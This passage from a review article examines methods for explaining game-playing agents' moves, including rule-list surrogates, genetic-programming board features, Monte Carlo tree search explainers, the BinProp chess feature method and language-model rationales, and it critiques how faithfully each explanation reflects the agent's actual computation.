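where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$. The rules therefore depend on the agent's probabilities as well as its moves. In the Connect Four example, a surrogate would no longer lose fidelity by choosing the other of two equally central columns, as long as the agent gave them nearly equal probabilities.

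Coppens and colleagues adapted CN2, an algorithm that builds a rule list one rule at a time. It scores each candidate rule by

$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{precision} - \text{base rate})$$

where the base rate is the share of all recorded states in which the rule's action was acceptable. A rule that covers half the states and is right in 80% of them, for an action acceptable in 60% of all states, scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

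For the grid, the algorithm found two rules, which were to go right until the last column and then go up. They are easy to remember and match the agent's moves almost everywhere, but they lead through the mud. Avoiding the mud contributed little to the score because it involved so few squares. A second stage, which adds detail to the rules, produced seven rules that lead around the mud.

The same thing happened with an agent that played a level of a Mario game, collecting red coins and avoiding green and blue ones. Coppens and colleagues recorded 50 episodes and obtained ten rules, seven of which recommend jumping. Jumping was usually the best action, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level, and the rules did not recommend that often enough. The researchers ran the agent again, found the states where its action differed from the action given by the rules, and used those states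 to split the rules responsible. The refined list scored about as well as the agent over 50 episodes.

The refined rules are harder to read. One has seven conditions, three of which concern what a single square does not contain. A similar score does not show that the rules produce the same moves as the agent, because there can be many ways to collect the same coins.

### Feature programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four

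Mario's rules use objects that the game already labels, such as bricks and coins. In *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming*, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2025) used genetic programming to generate the board features as well. This method keeps a population of small programs and repeatedly changes and recombines the better ones. Here, each program reads one or more cells of the board, compares their contents and returns yes or no. A simple program checks whether two particular cells contain the same thing. Longer ones combine such comparisons with "if", "and", "or" and "not".

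The agent was a minimax program, which chooses moves by looking ahead. Two minimax players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so Eberhardinger and colleagues had the agent play 100 games as X against an opponent that moved at random. These games produced 319 recorded moves.

The method has three steps:

1. Evolve features. A population of 200 programs ran for 50,000 generations. A program's fitness was the share of recorded positions in which it returned yes, or zero if it was already in a database of saved programs. Every 50 generations the best program joined the database, which ended up with 1,000.
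2. Filter them. A decision tree learned to predict the agent's moves from all 1,000 programs. Only 21 helped to reduce the tree's Gini impurity, and the researchers discarded the rest.
3. Explain moves. A second tree, fitted with the 21 remaining programs, supplied the path for each move, and a language model put the programs into English.

The first step does not use the agent's moves. A program that compares a cell with itself always returns yes, so it gets the highest possible fitness even though it is useless. Eberhardinger and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the tree to remove such programs. But a feature that matters only in rare positions has low fitness and may never reach the tree.

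The record also contains few hard positions. A player needs at least three moves to win at tic-tac-toe, and the record has 319 moves from 100 games, or about 3.2 per game. If it includes all of X's moves, X must have won at least 81 of the games in three moves. Such quick wins are expected against a random player, who fails to block a line of two about five times in six. The tree therefore learned mostly from openings and easy wins, with few positions in which X had to defend.

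Eberhardinger and colleagues print two paths from the tree. One establishes that X holds the top left and middle left cells and that the bottom left cell is empty. X can then win by completing the column, so this path gives a true and good reason for the move. The other path applies when X does not hold the middle left cell, and the researchers describe it as checking whether X can complete the top row. Its tests establish that X holds the top left cell, that the top right cell is empty and that the top middle cell is occupied, but not by whom. They give the same answers on this board, with X to move:

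```
X O .
. X .
. O .
```

O holds the middle of the top row, so X cannot complete that row, though X can win immediately by playing in the bottom right corner. A board can therefore pass every test even when the described reason is false. The English wording for this path also describes the top right cell as both empty and not empty, because the language model misread one of the programs.

In Connect Four, the researchers had two minimax agents with different search depths play each other and recorded 439 moves. Evolution over 100,000 generations produced 2,000 programs, and the tree used 379 of them. The explanations were too large to understand. Many of the programs looked at only one or two cells, which is enough for tic-tac-toe but reveals little about a board with 42 cells.

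These numbers suggest that the tree was close to memorising the record. A tree that uses 379 different yes-or-no features has at least 380 leaves, so each leaf covers fewer than 1.2 recorded moves on average. Eberhardinger and colleagues propose to reward programs that look at more cells, to add operations such as counting pieces, and to include the rules of the game.

The two printed paths show what the explanations look like. The paper does not report the tree's fidelity (how well it predicts the agent's moves) for either game, on recorded positions or on new ones.

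### Matching the moves without the method

Even perfect fidelity would not make these paths a description of how the agent chose its moves, because the agent's procedure is known. Minimax gives each position a value by working backwards from the end of the game:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the result} & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if it is X's turn} \\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if it is O's turn} \end{cases}$$

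Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. X chooses the move with the highest value, assuming O always replies as well as possible. In larger games, where the program cannot search to the end, it stops at a fixed depth and estimates the value there.

Unlike minimax, the tree tests a few cells in a fixed order and takes no account of O's possible next moves. Eberhardinger and colleagues nevertheless describe the programs on a path as "responsible for the decision making process of the agent". In their caption, they describe this process as checking the first column for a win and then, if two of X's discs are not there, checking the first row. Minimax gives neither the column nor the row priority.

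The description is most accurate for an immediate win. When minimax tries the bottom left cell, it finds that X has completed a line and values the move accordingly, so "It completes the column" matches a step in the computation. The description of an opening move has no such match, because minimax values the move by searching thousands of possible continuations, while the tree may reach the same move by testing whether a few cells are empty.

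Eberhardinger and colleagues chose minimax because it is deterministic and easier to interpret than a neural network, so they could check explanations against the real procedure. The same mismatch between explanation and procedure could occur with a trained network, where it would be much harder to notice. Editing the cells named in a path would be a stronger test than fidelity.

### Beyond the recorded positions

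If a Pac-Man agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north, a reader may assume it avoids walls in every direction. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2025) tests such assumptions with a method called LEGIBLE.

They recorded 600 episodes and used RIPPER, another rule-learning algorithm, to find rules for actions the agent takes and actions it avoids. They kept a rule only if it had at least 90% precision and at least 1% coverage. Next they rotated each rule to the other three directions and forced the agent to obey all four versions. If the agent already followed the general rule, its score would not change.

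For the rule about walls, the score went up in two levels. For some directions, the agents had learned only narrower versions of the rule, with extra conditions. Across six Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the rotated sets improved the score significantly. Enforcing a selection of them in the full-sized level raised the average score from about 1,590 to 2,014, while training the agent for twice as long did not help. A rule can therefore be precise in the situations it came from and still mislead a reader about very similar ones.

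Pac-Man has only a few possible actions. *ORCAID* (2026) adapts the approach to continuous actions. Because the surrogate's action then rarely matches the agent's exactly, the paper measures fidelity by the squared difference between the two.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, turn written explanations into rules that can choose actions. Their system sorts an agent's recorded states into levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar states and lists the common conditions for each action. For one agent, which adjusts the tilt of mobile phone antennas, the system lists the combinations of interference, signal strength and other measurements under which the agent tilts an antenna up. To use the list as a policy, a program finds the conditions that hold and picks the action that most often accompanied them.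 If none hold, it uses the nearest condition.

This makes it possible to measure how much of the agent's behaviour the text captures. Terra and colleagues count the states that no condition covers and the conditions that appear under more than one action, and measure fidelity and the reward that the rules earn. Rules that do better on one measure often do worse on another. In the antenna task, rules with two levels per measurement matched 70% of the agent's actions and earned a reward of 10.88, close to the agent's 11.08. Rules with six levels, tuned for fidelity, matched 80% but earned only 10.10. In a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, tuning for fidelity raised the share of matched actions from 91.6% to 93.7%, but it also raised the average number of conditions listed under more than one action from 1.9 to 3.5.

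How often an action appears in the record is also a poor guide to whether it is good. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) combines rules from several trained agents and, when rules conflict, follows the one whose action most often accompanied its condition. In the Acrobot task, this action matched the estimated best action in 22.5% of 200 test states, below the 26.7% expected by chance. Picking among the conflicting rules at random worked better.

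### Chess tactics as logical rules

Chess players have names for many patterns, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) expressed seven of these patterns as logical rules that recognise the pattern and suggest a move. The patterns came from PAL, a 1992 system that learned them from examples a person had labelled.

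Krishnan and Martens tested the rules on 325,830 positions from online games. They measured coverage, the share of positions where a rule applies, and divergence, the average gap between a chess engine's scores for its own best moves and for the moves a rule suggests. The rule for forks applied in 32% of positions. The rule for discovered threats, where moving one piece opens an attack by another, applied in 96%, so the presence of that pattern gives little reason to prefer any particular move.

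All seven rules suggested worse moves than a random player when scored by Stockfish 14, a strong engine. Five of the seven did better than random when scored by Maia, an engine trained to play like a human beginner. Krishnan and Martens limited both engines to looking one move ahead, which makes the scores less reliable. Even so, "it makes a fork" can be true of the board without being a good reason for the move. Divergence measures how good the suggested moves are rather than how well the rules predict a particular agent, so it is evidence about the game claim.

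In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) instead learned rules from players' moves. Their algorithm looked for logical rules that fit 1,297 moves by beginners and excluded moves the beginners did not make. On 100 further positions, the moves suggested by the rules had Stockfish scores closer to those of the beginners' moves than random moves did. This is some evidence for the prediction claim, but random play is an easy standard to beat.

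### Agents whose policy is made of features

A surrogate is unnecessary if the policy itself consists of readable features. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games*, describe such features for the Ludii system. Each feature $\varphi_i(s,a)$ checks for a pattern around a move, such as an enemy piece next to the destination, and returns 1 or 0. The policy gives every feature a weight $\theta_i$, adds up the weights of those that hold, and turns the totals into probabilities:

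$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_i \theta_i \varphi_i(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{b}\exp\left(\sum_i \theta_i \varphi_i(s,b)\right)}$$

where $b$ runs over all legal moves. The ratio between the probabilities of two moves therefore depends only on the features in which they differ:

$$\log\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,b)} = \sum_i \theta_i\left(\varphi_i(s,a) - \varphi_i(s,b)\right)$$

Suppose a policy of this kind plays Connect Four with a weight of 2 for blocking a win and 0.5 for taking the centre. In position A, column 4 does both, so its total is 2.5 higher than that of a move with neither feature, which makes it about 12 times as likely. A second policy with the two weights swapped would give column 4 the same advantage. A template would print the same sentence for both policies, but the weights show that the first chose the column mainly for the block and the second mainly for the centre. If the threat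 were at the edge of the board instead, the first policy would be about 4.5 times as likely to block as to take the centre, and the odds would be reversed for the second.

The weights therefore show what the policy computes, without any need for a fidelity test. But identifying which feature mattered takes some care. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* that a single weight can mislead when features tend to occur together. In chess, pawns normally move diagonally only to capture, so "a pawn moves diagonally" and "a pawn moves diagonally onto an enemy piece" almost always hold together. Training could divide the weight between them in any proportion with hardly any effect on play.

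A full policy can also have between 472 and 852 features, depending on the game, which is a lot of weights to read. Soemers and colleagues therefore fitted decision trees to these policies in 43 games, which brings back some of the problems of surrogates. They judged the trees mainly by how well they played, not by how often they matched the original policy. Trees with simpler, more readable output generally played worse.

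The chosen feature could also depend on what the tree had to predict. For the first player in tic-tac-toe, Soemers and colleagues show two trees with a single test each. The tree that predicts a move's total weight tests whether the move blocks a line of two. The tree that predicts how close a move comes to being the policy's top-ranked move uses a test that in practice picks out the centre. Both features are sensible, but a reader who saw only one tree would get a different impression of what matters most in the policy depending on which tree it was.

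In Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of the board, one tree first tested whether a move was in the second ring of cells from the edge, and strongly discouraged such moves. Soemers and colleagues know of no strategic reason for this and suspect that the policy picked it up from weak play during training. The rule may therefore describe the policy's preferences accurately even though it is a bad reason for choosing a move.

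The weights explain only the policy. Soemers and colleagues also use these policies to guide Monte Carlo tree search, where the move depends on both the weights and what the search finds.

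## Explaining a move from search results and continuations

A Connect Four agent that uses search considers other columns before it chooses column 4. It looks several moves ahead from each one and scores the positions it reaches, and a program can save the results. Two agents that always play the same moves may still leave very different records, so explanations built from those records can differ.

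### What a search leaves behind

For each legal move, Monte Carlo tree search stores a visit count and the average value of the continuations it tried. Following the most visited move at each step gives the main expected line of play, which chess programmers call the principal variation.

Some versions also record proven results. A score-bounded search keeps a lower and an upper limit on the result each move can still lead to. These limits start at a loss (−1) and a win (+1) and tighten as the search reaches finished games. If the lower limit rises to +1, the move is a proven win, and if the upper limit falls to −1, it is a proven loss. The limits follow from the rules of the game, not from estimates.

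Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, built an explainer on such records for Ludii, which contains more than 1,400 games. Their agent averages the results of simulated games, and the paper describes no trained network. In one Connect Four position the record included these three columns:

| Column | Visits | Average result | Proven result |
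|---|---|---|---|
| E | 64 | 0.59 | Win |
| A | 10 | 0.00 | None |
| C | 5 | 0.20 | Loss |

The agent played column E. The program printed the explanation that this move "leads to a proven win in 2 turns", along with a likely continuation in which the opponent plays column A and the agent plays column E again.

To describe moves without a proven result, the program turns an average result $q$ into a win probability:

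$$p = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

This formula gives column C a 60% chance of winning, although it loses by force. Its average came from only five visits, and the proof overrides it. The printed continuation shows one reply by the opponent, but a proven win means that every reply loses.

### Templates for "why" and "why not"

Kowalski and colleagues use rules to select the facts worth mentioning and templates to put them into words. An explanation may include how many moves look good or bad, how far the chosen move is ahead of the next best, and whether the agent's prospects have improved since its last turn.

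Additional statistics allow more specific reasons. In Breakthrough, each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board. The agent chose a move with an estimated win rate of 87%, 13 percentage points above the next best. Three other moves scored at least 11 points higher than it on one statistic, the average result of a move wherever it occurs in the simulated games. The chosen move scored far above all the others on another statistic, which also takes the preceding move into account. The program printed both comparisons, from which a reader can conclude that the move is usually unremarkable but is a strong reply to the opponent's last move.

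A contrastive explanation compares the chosen move with a particular alternative. *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) describes a program that gives such explanations for Connect Four and Breakthrough. A user can enter "explain decision" to compare the agent's move with all the others, or "why not" and a move to compare it with that one. The program then shows the main expected line after each move and summarises how the simulated games went.

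For the summary, Baier and Kaisers chose outcomes that players care about, such as completing a certain line of four or, in Breakthrough, losing a certain piece. Let $n(a)$ be the number of simulated games that begin with move $a$, and $n_c(a)$ the number of those in which outcome $c$ occurs. The program compares moves $a$ and $b$ by the difference

$$\frac{n_c(a)}{n(a)} - \frac{n_c(b)}{n(b)}$$

Suppose the opponent completes the bottom row in 2% of simulated games after column 4 and in 40% after column 5. The program can give this difference of 38 percentage points as a reason against column 5. A person chose the vocabulary, as in State2Explanation, but the numbers come from the agent's search and can differ between agents that play the same move.

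The user can also look further down the tree or ask the agent to search a neglected move for longer. Baier and Kaisers included the second option because a search can neglect a good move that did badly by chance in its first few simulations. Two runs of the same search can also build different trees and choose different moves, so a record of one run may not show which move the agent usually prefers. Neither Baier and Kaisers nor Kowalski and colleagues tested their explanations on users.

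### Where the report of the search ends and interpretation begins

An AlphaZero-style agent picks its move from the visit counts, so "Column 4 had the most visits" faithfully reports the last step. Kowalski and colleagues give a similar example from Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, which is played on nine small boards. One move had a win estimate 0.02 percentage points higher than the agent's choice, and the program explained that the move with the higher estimate had fewer visits. This explanation names a real part of the procedure, since visits decide such cases, but it would sound odd to a person, who might expect the agent to choose the move it estimated to be better.

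Other parts of these explanations need more caution, including "win probability". The formula gives 50% to a move that always draws and never wins. The averages also depend on how well the program plays both sides in the simulated games, so the reported danger can change even when the position is the same. In position A, if X ignores the threat, O can win immediately in column 4. A simulated opponent that moves at random takes that win on its next turn one time in seven, while one that has learned to look for wins takes it almost every time.

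In an example from Gomoku, where the aim is to line up five stones, the agent had 221 legal moves. Its program rated the position as balanced, with a win estimate of 55%, but rated 89 moves as highly likely wins and 84 as highly likely losses. The move labels probably come from tiny samples, because the search made 4,671 passes and 1,111 of them went to the chosen move, leaving an average of about 16 for each of the others. One rejected move had a win estimate of 100% but was not a proven win.

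The program printed that the chosen move "was not chosen based on that metric" and cited another statistic, which credits a move with the results of simulated games in which it appeared later on. This statistic was slightly worse for the rejected move. The search used it to decide which moves to explore, so the reason is believable. But the program inferred the statistic's influence by comparing numbers after the search, without repeating the search with the statistic switched off, so the word "because" in its explanation is an interpretation of those numbers.

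Language models can add even more interpretation. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer questions about the search of an agent that crosses slippery ice and tries to avoid holes. In their sample answer, the model correctly explains that moving left had the best average value, −0.733 against −0.761 for right and −0.789 for down. It then adds that the agent rejected the other moves for their "high Risk Rates". But the answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one place and 78.4% in another, and the chosen move, left, had a risk of 58.4%. The paper describes no step in which the search compares these rates. Of 21 answers, 15 passed every check for key information, but the checks mainly tested whether an answer mentioned the information.

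If the saved tree has too little information about a move, Lu and colleagues' system runs more simulations from that point before it answers. This can make the answer better advice, but a less faithful account of the decision, because the agent chose its move without the new simulations.

### The network's estimates remain unexplained

Suppose an AlphaZero-style agent makes 700 of its 1,000 search visits to column 4, with an average value of 0.4. A user who asks why the average is 0.4 can open the tree and find the positions that contributed to it. Some may be finished games, which need no further explanation. For most of the others, the tree contains only a number from the network, perhaps 0.5. It doesn't show which features of the position led to that number or to the network's move probabilities.

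A search can produce many such numbers. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, or up to 4.8 million in a one-minute move, while Stockfish searched 70 million per second. AlphaZero needed far fewer because its network picked out the promising lines. Much of its search's effectiveness therefore depended on the network's estimates, which the search tree does not explain.

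Inspecting a tree can still show that some estimates are wrong. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, examined an agent that plays a strategy game in which two armies attack each other's bases. The agent looked two turns ahead and used learned functions to choose which moves to consider, to predict the next state and to score the final one. Lam and colleagues call the agent's search tree "a sound certificate of the decision", and it contains every step from those predictions to the move.

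Five developers and designers of the system spent about four hours looking through trees from games the agent had lost. They found a prediction that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules do not allow, and another in which the opponent had units it had no building to produce. They could spot these errors because the predicted states were readable, unlike the hidden states in a MuZero tree. The trees did not show why the network made the errors, but Lam and colleagues suspected that it had seen too few training games in which its bases were nearly destroyed.

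An explanation can also describe the search accurately without giving a good reason to play the move. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo, a very strong Go program in the AlphaZero style, with a perfect solver for certain endgames. In one puzzle, only K1 wins. KataGo's network initially gave a high probability to J13, which loses. The search then shifted to F11, which also loses, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went there. The explanation "F11 had the most visits" would accurately describe the search but wouldn't help a player find the winning move.

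In another puzzle, KataGo began to choose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as it searched more. An explanation of its choice would therefore depend on when the search stopped. The win estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so a reader could not tell from the search record that those moves lost.

### BinProp and the search for useful features

Search records consist of moves and numbers, so someone has to supply ideas such as a weak king before an explanation can use them. Baier and Kaisers did this by hand. In October 2026, Press and Golubev published BinProp, a method in which a language model proposes the ideas. Their main experiments explain the preferences of Stockfish 18, which, unlike the 2016 version, evaluates positions with a neural network.

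The method starts from 200,000 positions from strong players' online games. In half of them, Stockfish puts the player to move ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns, and in the other half it puts that player behind by the same amount. A language model proposes a feature, which Press and Golubev call a motif, as a short Python program that returns true or false for any position. BinProp then measures how well the feature separates the two halves:

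$$\Delta(f) = \Pr[f = 1 \mid \text{winning}] - \Pr[f = 1 \mid \text{losing}]$$

The feature "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its separation is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a feature only if its separation exceeds one percentage point, which is a low threshold.

BinProp also rejects a proposed feature if its overlap with an existing one exceeds 70%, unless the new feature separates the positions better, in which case it replaces the old one. For example, one model proposed a feature for having a surplus of pieces other than pawns, which held in 10,870 winning positions. The player was also ahead in material in all of them, so BinProp rejected the feature as a near-duplicate.

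After each proposal, the language model receives the result and, for many failures, examples of positions where the feature went wrong. This continues for 100 rounds. Eight language models produced 192 features in total, from 11 for Kimi-K3 to 44 for GPT-5.5. Some are familiar, such as having both bishops when the opponent does not. Opus 5 found a more unusual one, which holds when the share of legal moves that would risk losing the moved piece is much larger for the opponent than for the player.

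### Comparing the better move with a worse one

A feature that correlates with winning in general may have nothing to do with a particular move. BinProp therefore explains why Stockfish prefers one move to another by having Stockfish continue the game from both and comparing the resulting positions. The positive examples are positions that follow the better move and keep its advantage, and the negative examples are positions that follow the worse move, which loses the advantage. Press and Golubev keep only quiet positions, with no king in check and no obvious capture pending, because counting pieces halfway through an exchange would be misleading.

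The method uses four positives and four negatives. A feature's fit is the share of positives in which it is true or the share of negatives in which it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks the features by separation times fit, $\Delta(f) \times \text{fit}(f)$, and returns the top three. For example, a feature with a separation of 0.20 that is true in all four positives and false in three of the four negatives has a fit of 0.75 and a rank value of $0.20 \times 0.75 = 0.15$.

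A feature can fit these eight positions by accident. In one example, Black has a pawn on the square d6 in the positive position but not in the negative one. "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the two but does not explain who stands better. Press and Golubev therefore add nearby negatives. They follow a good continuation almost to its end, then have the player with the advantage make a weaker move that loses it. The resulting position looks much like a positive, and in this example the pawn is still on d6. A feature that is true there reflects something other than the advantage.

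To score a feature, they test it on 24 positions that the method has not seen: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. The generalization score is the lowest of the three accuracies:

$$G(f) = \min\left(\frac{\text{positives where } f \text{ is true}}{8},\ \frac{\text{negatives where } f \text{ is false}}{8},\ \frac{\text{nearby negatives where } f \text{ is false}}{8}\right)$$

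For example, a feature might be true in seven of the eight positives, and false in all eight negatives but only three of the eight nearby negatives. Its accuracies are then 87.5%, 100% and 37.5%, and its score is the lowest of these, 37.5%. Averaging them would give 75%. Taking the minimum means that high accuracy on the easier groups can't make up for low accuracy on the hardest.

### How well the features generalize

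Press and Golubev tested BinProp on 100 positions from master games and compared it with direct prompting, in which the same language model looks at the eight example positions and proposes three features of its own. The scores are averages in percent:

| Language model | Direct prompting | BinProp | Gain in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 7.2 (4.0 to 10.3) |
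| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 | 20.5 | 14.4 (10.5 to 18.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 | 21.4 | 4.2 (−0.4 to 8.8) |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 13.6 (8.9 to 18.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 18.2 (14.7 to 21.8) |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 (13.2 to 20.6) |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 | 29.1 | 24.2 (21.0 to 27.5) |
| Fable 5 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 26.5 (22.0 to 31.1) |

Every model scored higher with BinProp than under direct prompting, though the interval for DeepSeek's improvement includes zero. Fable 5 scored lowest under direct prompting and highest with BinProp. Without BinProp, it tended to propose features tied to particular squares, such as a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. That feature fitted the examples but also every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

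The gains are clear, but the scores are low. A program that answered true or false at random for each position would average about 35% on this measure, more than any of the eight models. This comparison is a little unfair to real features, because they tend to give the same answer for positions a few moves apart, and a feature that gives the same answer for all 24 positions scores zero. Even so, a score of 29.6% means that many of the reasons BinProp selects fail on at least one of the three groups.

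Part of the problem is choosing among the features. When Press and Golubev used the test answers to pick the best of the three features BinProp had already selected, the average over the eight models rose from 23.5% to 35.6%. In a comparison on four models, BinProp's ranking formula worked only about as well as picking at random among features with adequate fit. Requiring adequate fit mattered far more. When the program dropped that requirement and ranked features by separation alone, Qwen's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%. So the features BinProp prints have to suit the position, but there is little reason to think the one it puts first is more important than another that also fits.

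The method had mixed success in other games. All eight models improved in Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In draughts, seven improved, but Fable 5 fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

Press and Golubev also checked whether higher-scoring features contain better chess knowledge. They drew many sets of ten features, fitted a simple evaluation to each set, and measured how often the evaluation agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Evaluations fitted to higher-scoring sets agreed more often (correlation 0.66). This supports the game claim, since the features help tell good positions from bad ones.

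### What chess masters preferred

Fifteen titled players took part in a further study: nine FIDE Masters, three International Masters, two National Masters and a Candidate Master. Each question showed them two positions and two explanations of why one was better, one from BinProp and one from direct prompting of the same language model. The players did not know which was which. They made 232 choices:

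| Questions | Choices | Preferred BinProp (95% interval) | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% (48.5 to 70.9) | 60.8% (49.8 to 71.5) |
| At least 75% of players agreed | 133 | 66.9% (49.6 to 82.8) | 68.4% (51.4 to 84.0) |
| All players agreed | 71 | 74.6% (48.4 to 94.7) | 77.5% (52.9 to 95.2) |

The players leaned towards BinProp, but all three of its intervals include 50%, so masters may have no preference between the methods. The evidence that they prefer higher-scoring explanations is slightly stronger. Thirteen of the 15 players chose these more often, and the interval lies above 50% where most players agreed. However, Press and Golubev could form the agreement groups only after seeing the answers, and the intervals treat the groups as fixed.

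When two masters judged the same question, they chose the same explanation only 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be because a strong position usually has several good features, and players can reasonably differ about which one best explains its strength.

### A reason that works in the game

The score applies to the Python program. Press and Golubev produce the written explanation afterwards. A script fills in templates with facts from the board, such as which squares a bishop attacks, and a language model rewords the result. Another script checks the claims it can verify, such as where the pieces stand. Even when those claims are correct, the score does not fully apply to the explanation, because a single program may return true for several different reasons. Of Fable 5's 20 features, 19 combine several ideas. The explanation describes the reason that applied in the position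 shown, while the score covers all the reasons together.

Press and Golubev say they measure how well the ideas in an explanation distinguish good positions from bad ones, not whether those ideas reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. The engine influences these explanations more than it influences a fixed template, because it supplies the scores and continuations. But BinProp generates those continuations to explain the move, and they are not a record of the search that chose it. Stockfish's network may also have based its scores on something quite different from the features BinProp finds.

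Press and Golubev's most famous example is move 37, which AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's developers thought a human would choose it one time in 10,000. BinProp explains the move with three features that hold after it but not after three alternatives. KataGo, a different program, chose the alternatives and estimated who was ahead after each move. The three features may well be good reasons for the move, but the explanation uses nothing from AlphaGo except the move itself.

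## Fluent wording and how people judge it

A template can print only sentences that someone wrote in advance. A language model, or a smaller text generator trained on people's comments, can write a new sentence for every move, mention plans and dangers, and sound like a player thinking aloud. Press and Golubev used a language model mainly to reword facts that a script had collected, but other researchers let the generator supply the reason for the move.

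### Reasons learned from people playing the game

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, built a system that explains an agent's moves in Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. They call these explanations rationales, meaning that they justify an action in terms of how a person would think about it. They state that rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process of an agent".

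To collect examples, Ehsan and colleagues had 60 people play a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each action while the player explained it aloud. Software transcribed the explanations and the players corrected them, which produced more than 2,000 explanations, each paired with a game state and an action. The researchers then trained a type of network common in machine translation to turn a description of the game into a sentence. The description lists the objects on the screen, the frog's position, its latest action and its remaining lives. One version of the generator received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog, and another the whole screen.

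As with a template, the agent contributes nothing to this input except its action. The generator's reasons come from the 60 players.

A further 128 people watched five short videos of an agent playing. Each video came with three rationales for the same action: one from the generator, one that three researchers had chosen as the best human explanation, and one picked at random from the human explanations. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each rationale:

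- made them confident in the agent's ability
- looked as if a human had made it
- adequately justified the action
- helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did

The generated rationales scored well above the random ones on all four and below the hand-picked ones.

The ratings measure plausibility. Even the last statement, which sounds like a test of faithfulness, could not test it, because the participants had no way to find out why the agent had acted. Their written comments show that they gave higher ratings to rationales that described the frog's surroundings correctly and that they could relate to. One asked, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" An agent that had memorised a safe sequence of jumps and ignored the cars could therefore get high ratings for a rationale about avoiding a car.

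### Giving a language model evidence about the agent

A generator can do better if it receives information about how the agent behaves. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, fitted a decision tree to an agent's recorded actions. They then gave a language model the path of tests that led to the action being explained, a description of the task and some worked examples. In their main task, a medic and an engineer search a grid of rooms, clear rubble and rescue victims. The researchers had programmed the agents' strategies, so they knew the real reason for each action.

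Under one strategy, the agents clear rubble and treat victims as soon as they find them. Under the other, they explore every room first. In some situations both strategies lead to the same action, and Zhang and colleagues checked by hand how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy there, in 20 cases for each figure:

| What GPT-4 received about the agent's behaviour | Rescue-first agents | Explore-first agents |
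|---|---|---|
| The path through the fitted tree | 90% | 90% |
| A sample of the agent's past states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% |

GPT-4 tended to assume that a rescuer would start by rescuing. This sensible guess produced correct explanations of agents that did so. GPT-4's explanations of agents that explored first were just as readable but wrong every time. Fluent text makes this problem worse than a template would, because a language model will usually guess at a strategy, which a template cannot do.

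The tree path fixed most of this, although it ties the explanation to the surrogate rather than to the agent's own computation. Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations are not guaranteed to describe how the agent actually makes decisions.

They also asked 29 people to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations. What people marked was not significantly related to which statements were actually false. People also did not clearly prefer the explanations based on the tree to those based on past states and actions. Some said in interviews that they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

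People preferred the language model's wording of a tree path to a template's wording of the same path. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same preference among 32 participants and suggests this is because the templates often mentioned unhelpful tests, such as "not in room", while the language model and human writers tended to choose the same, more relevant features. Leaving out unhelpful tests makes an explanation easier to read, but the language model chooses what to leave out by what seems relevant to the task, without checking which tests mattered to the agent.

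### Checking chess commentary claim by claim

False statements are easier to catch in commentary on board games, because a program can check much of what a commentator writes. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) used this to build ACT-Eval, a method for finding false statements in chess commentary.

A language model first splits the commentary into claims, and each claim into sub-claims. One example is the claim that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. A second language model, the judge, then checks the sub-claims with more than 15 chess tools, which can find a piece, list the squares it attacks, play out a line or get an evaluation from Stockfish. In the example, the queen is in the centre, but it does not attack b4 and a pawn blocks the e-file. A claim counts as incorrect if any of its sub-claims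 is false. For some positions, the judge also compares the correct claims with points made by expert commentators.

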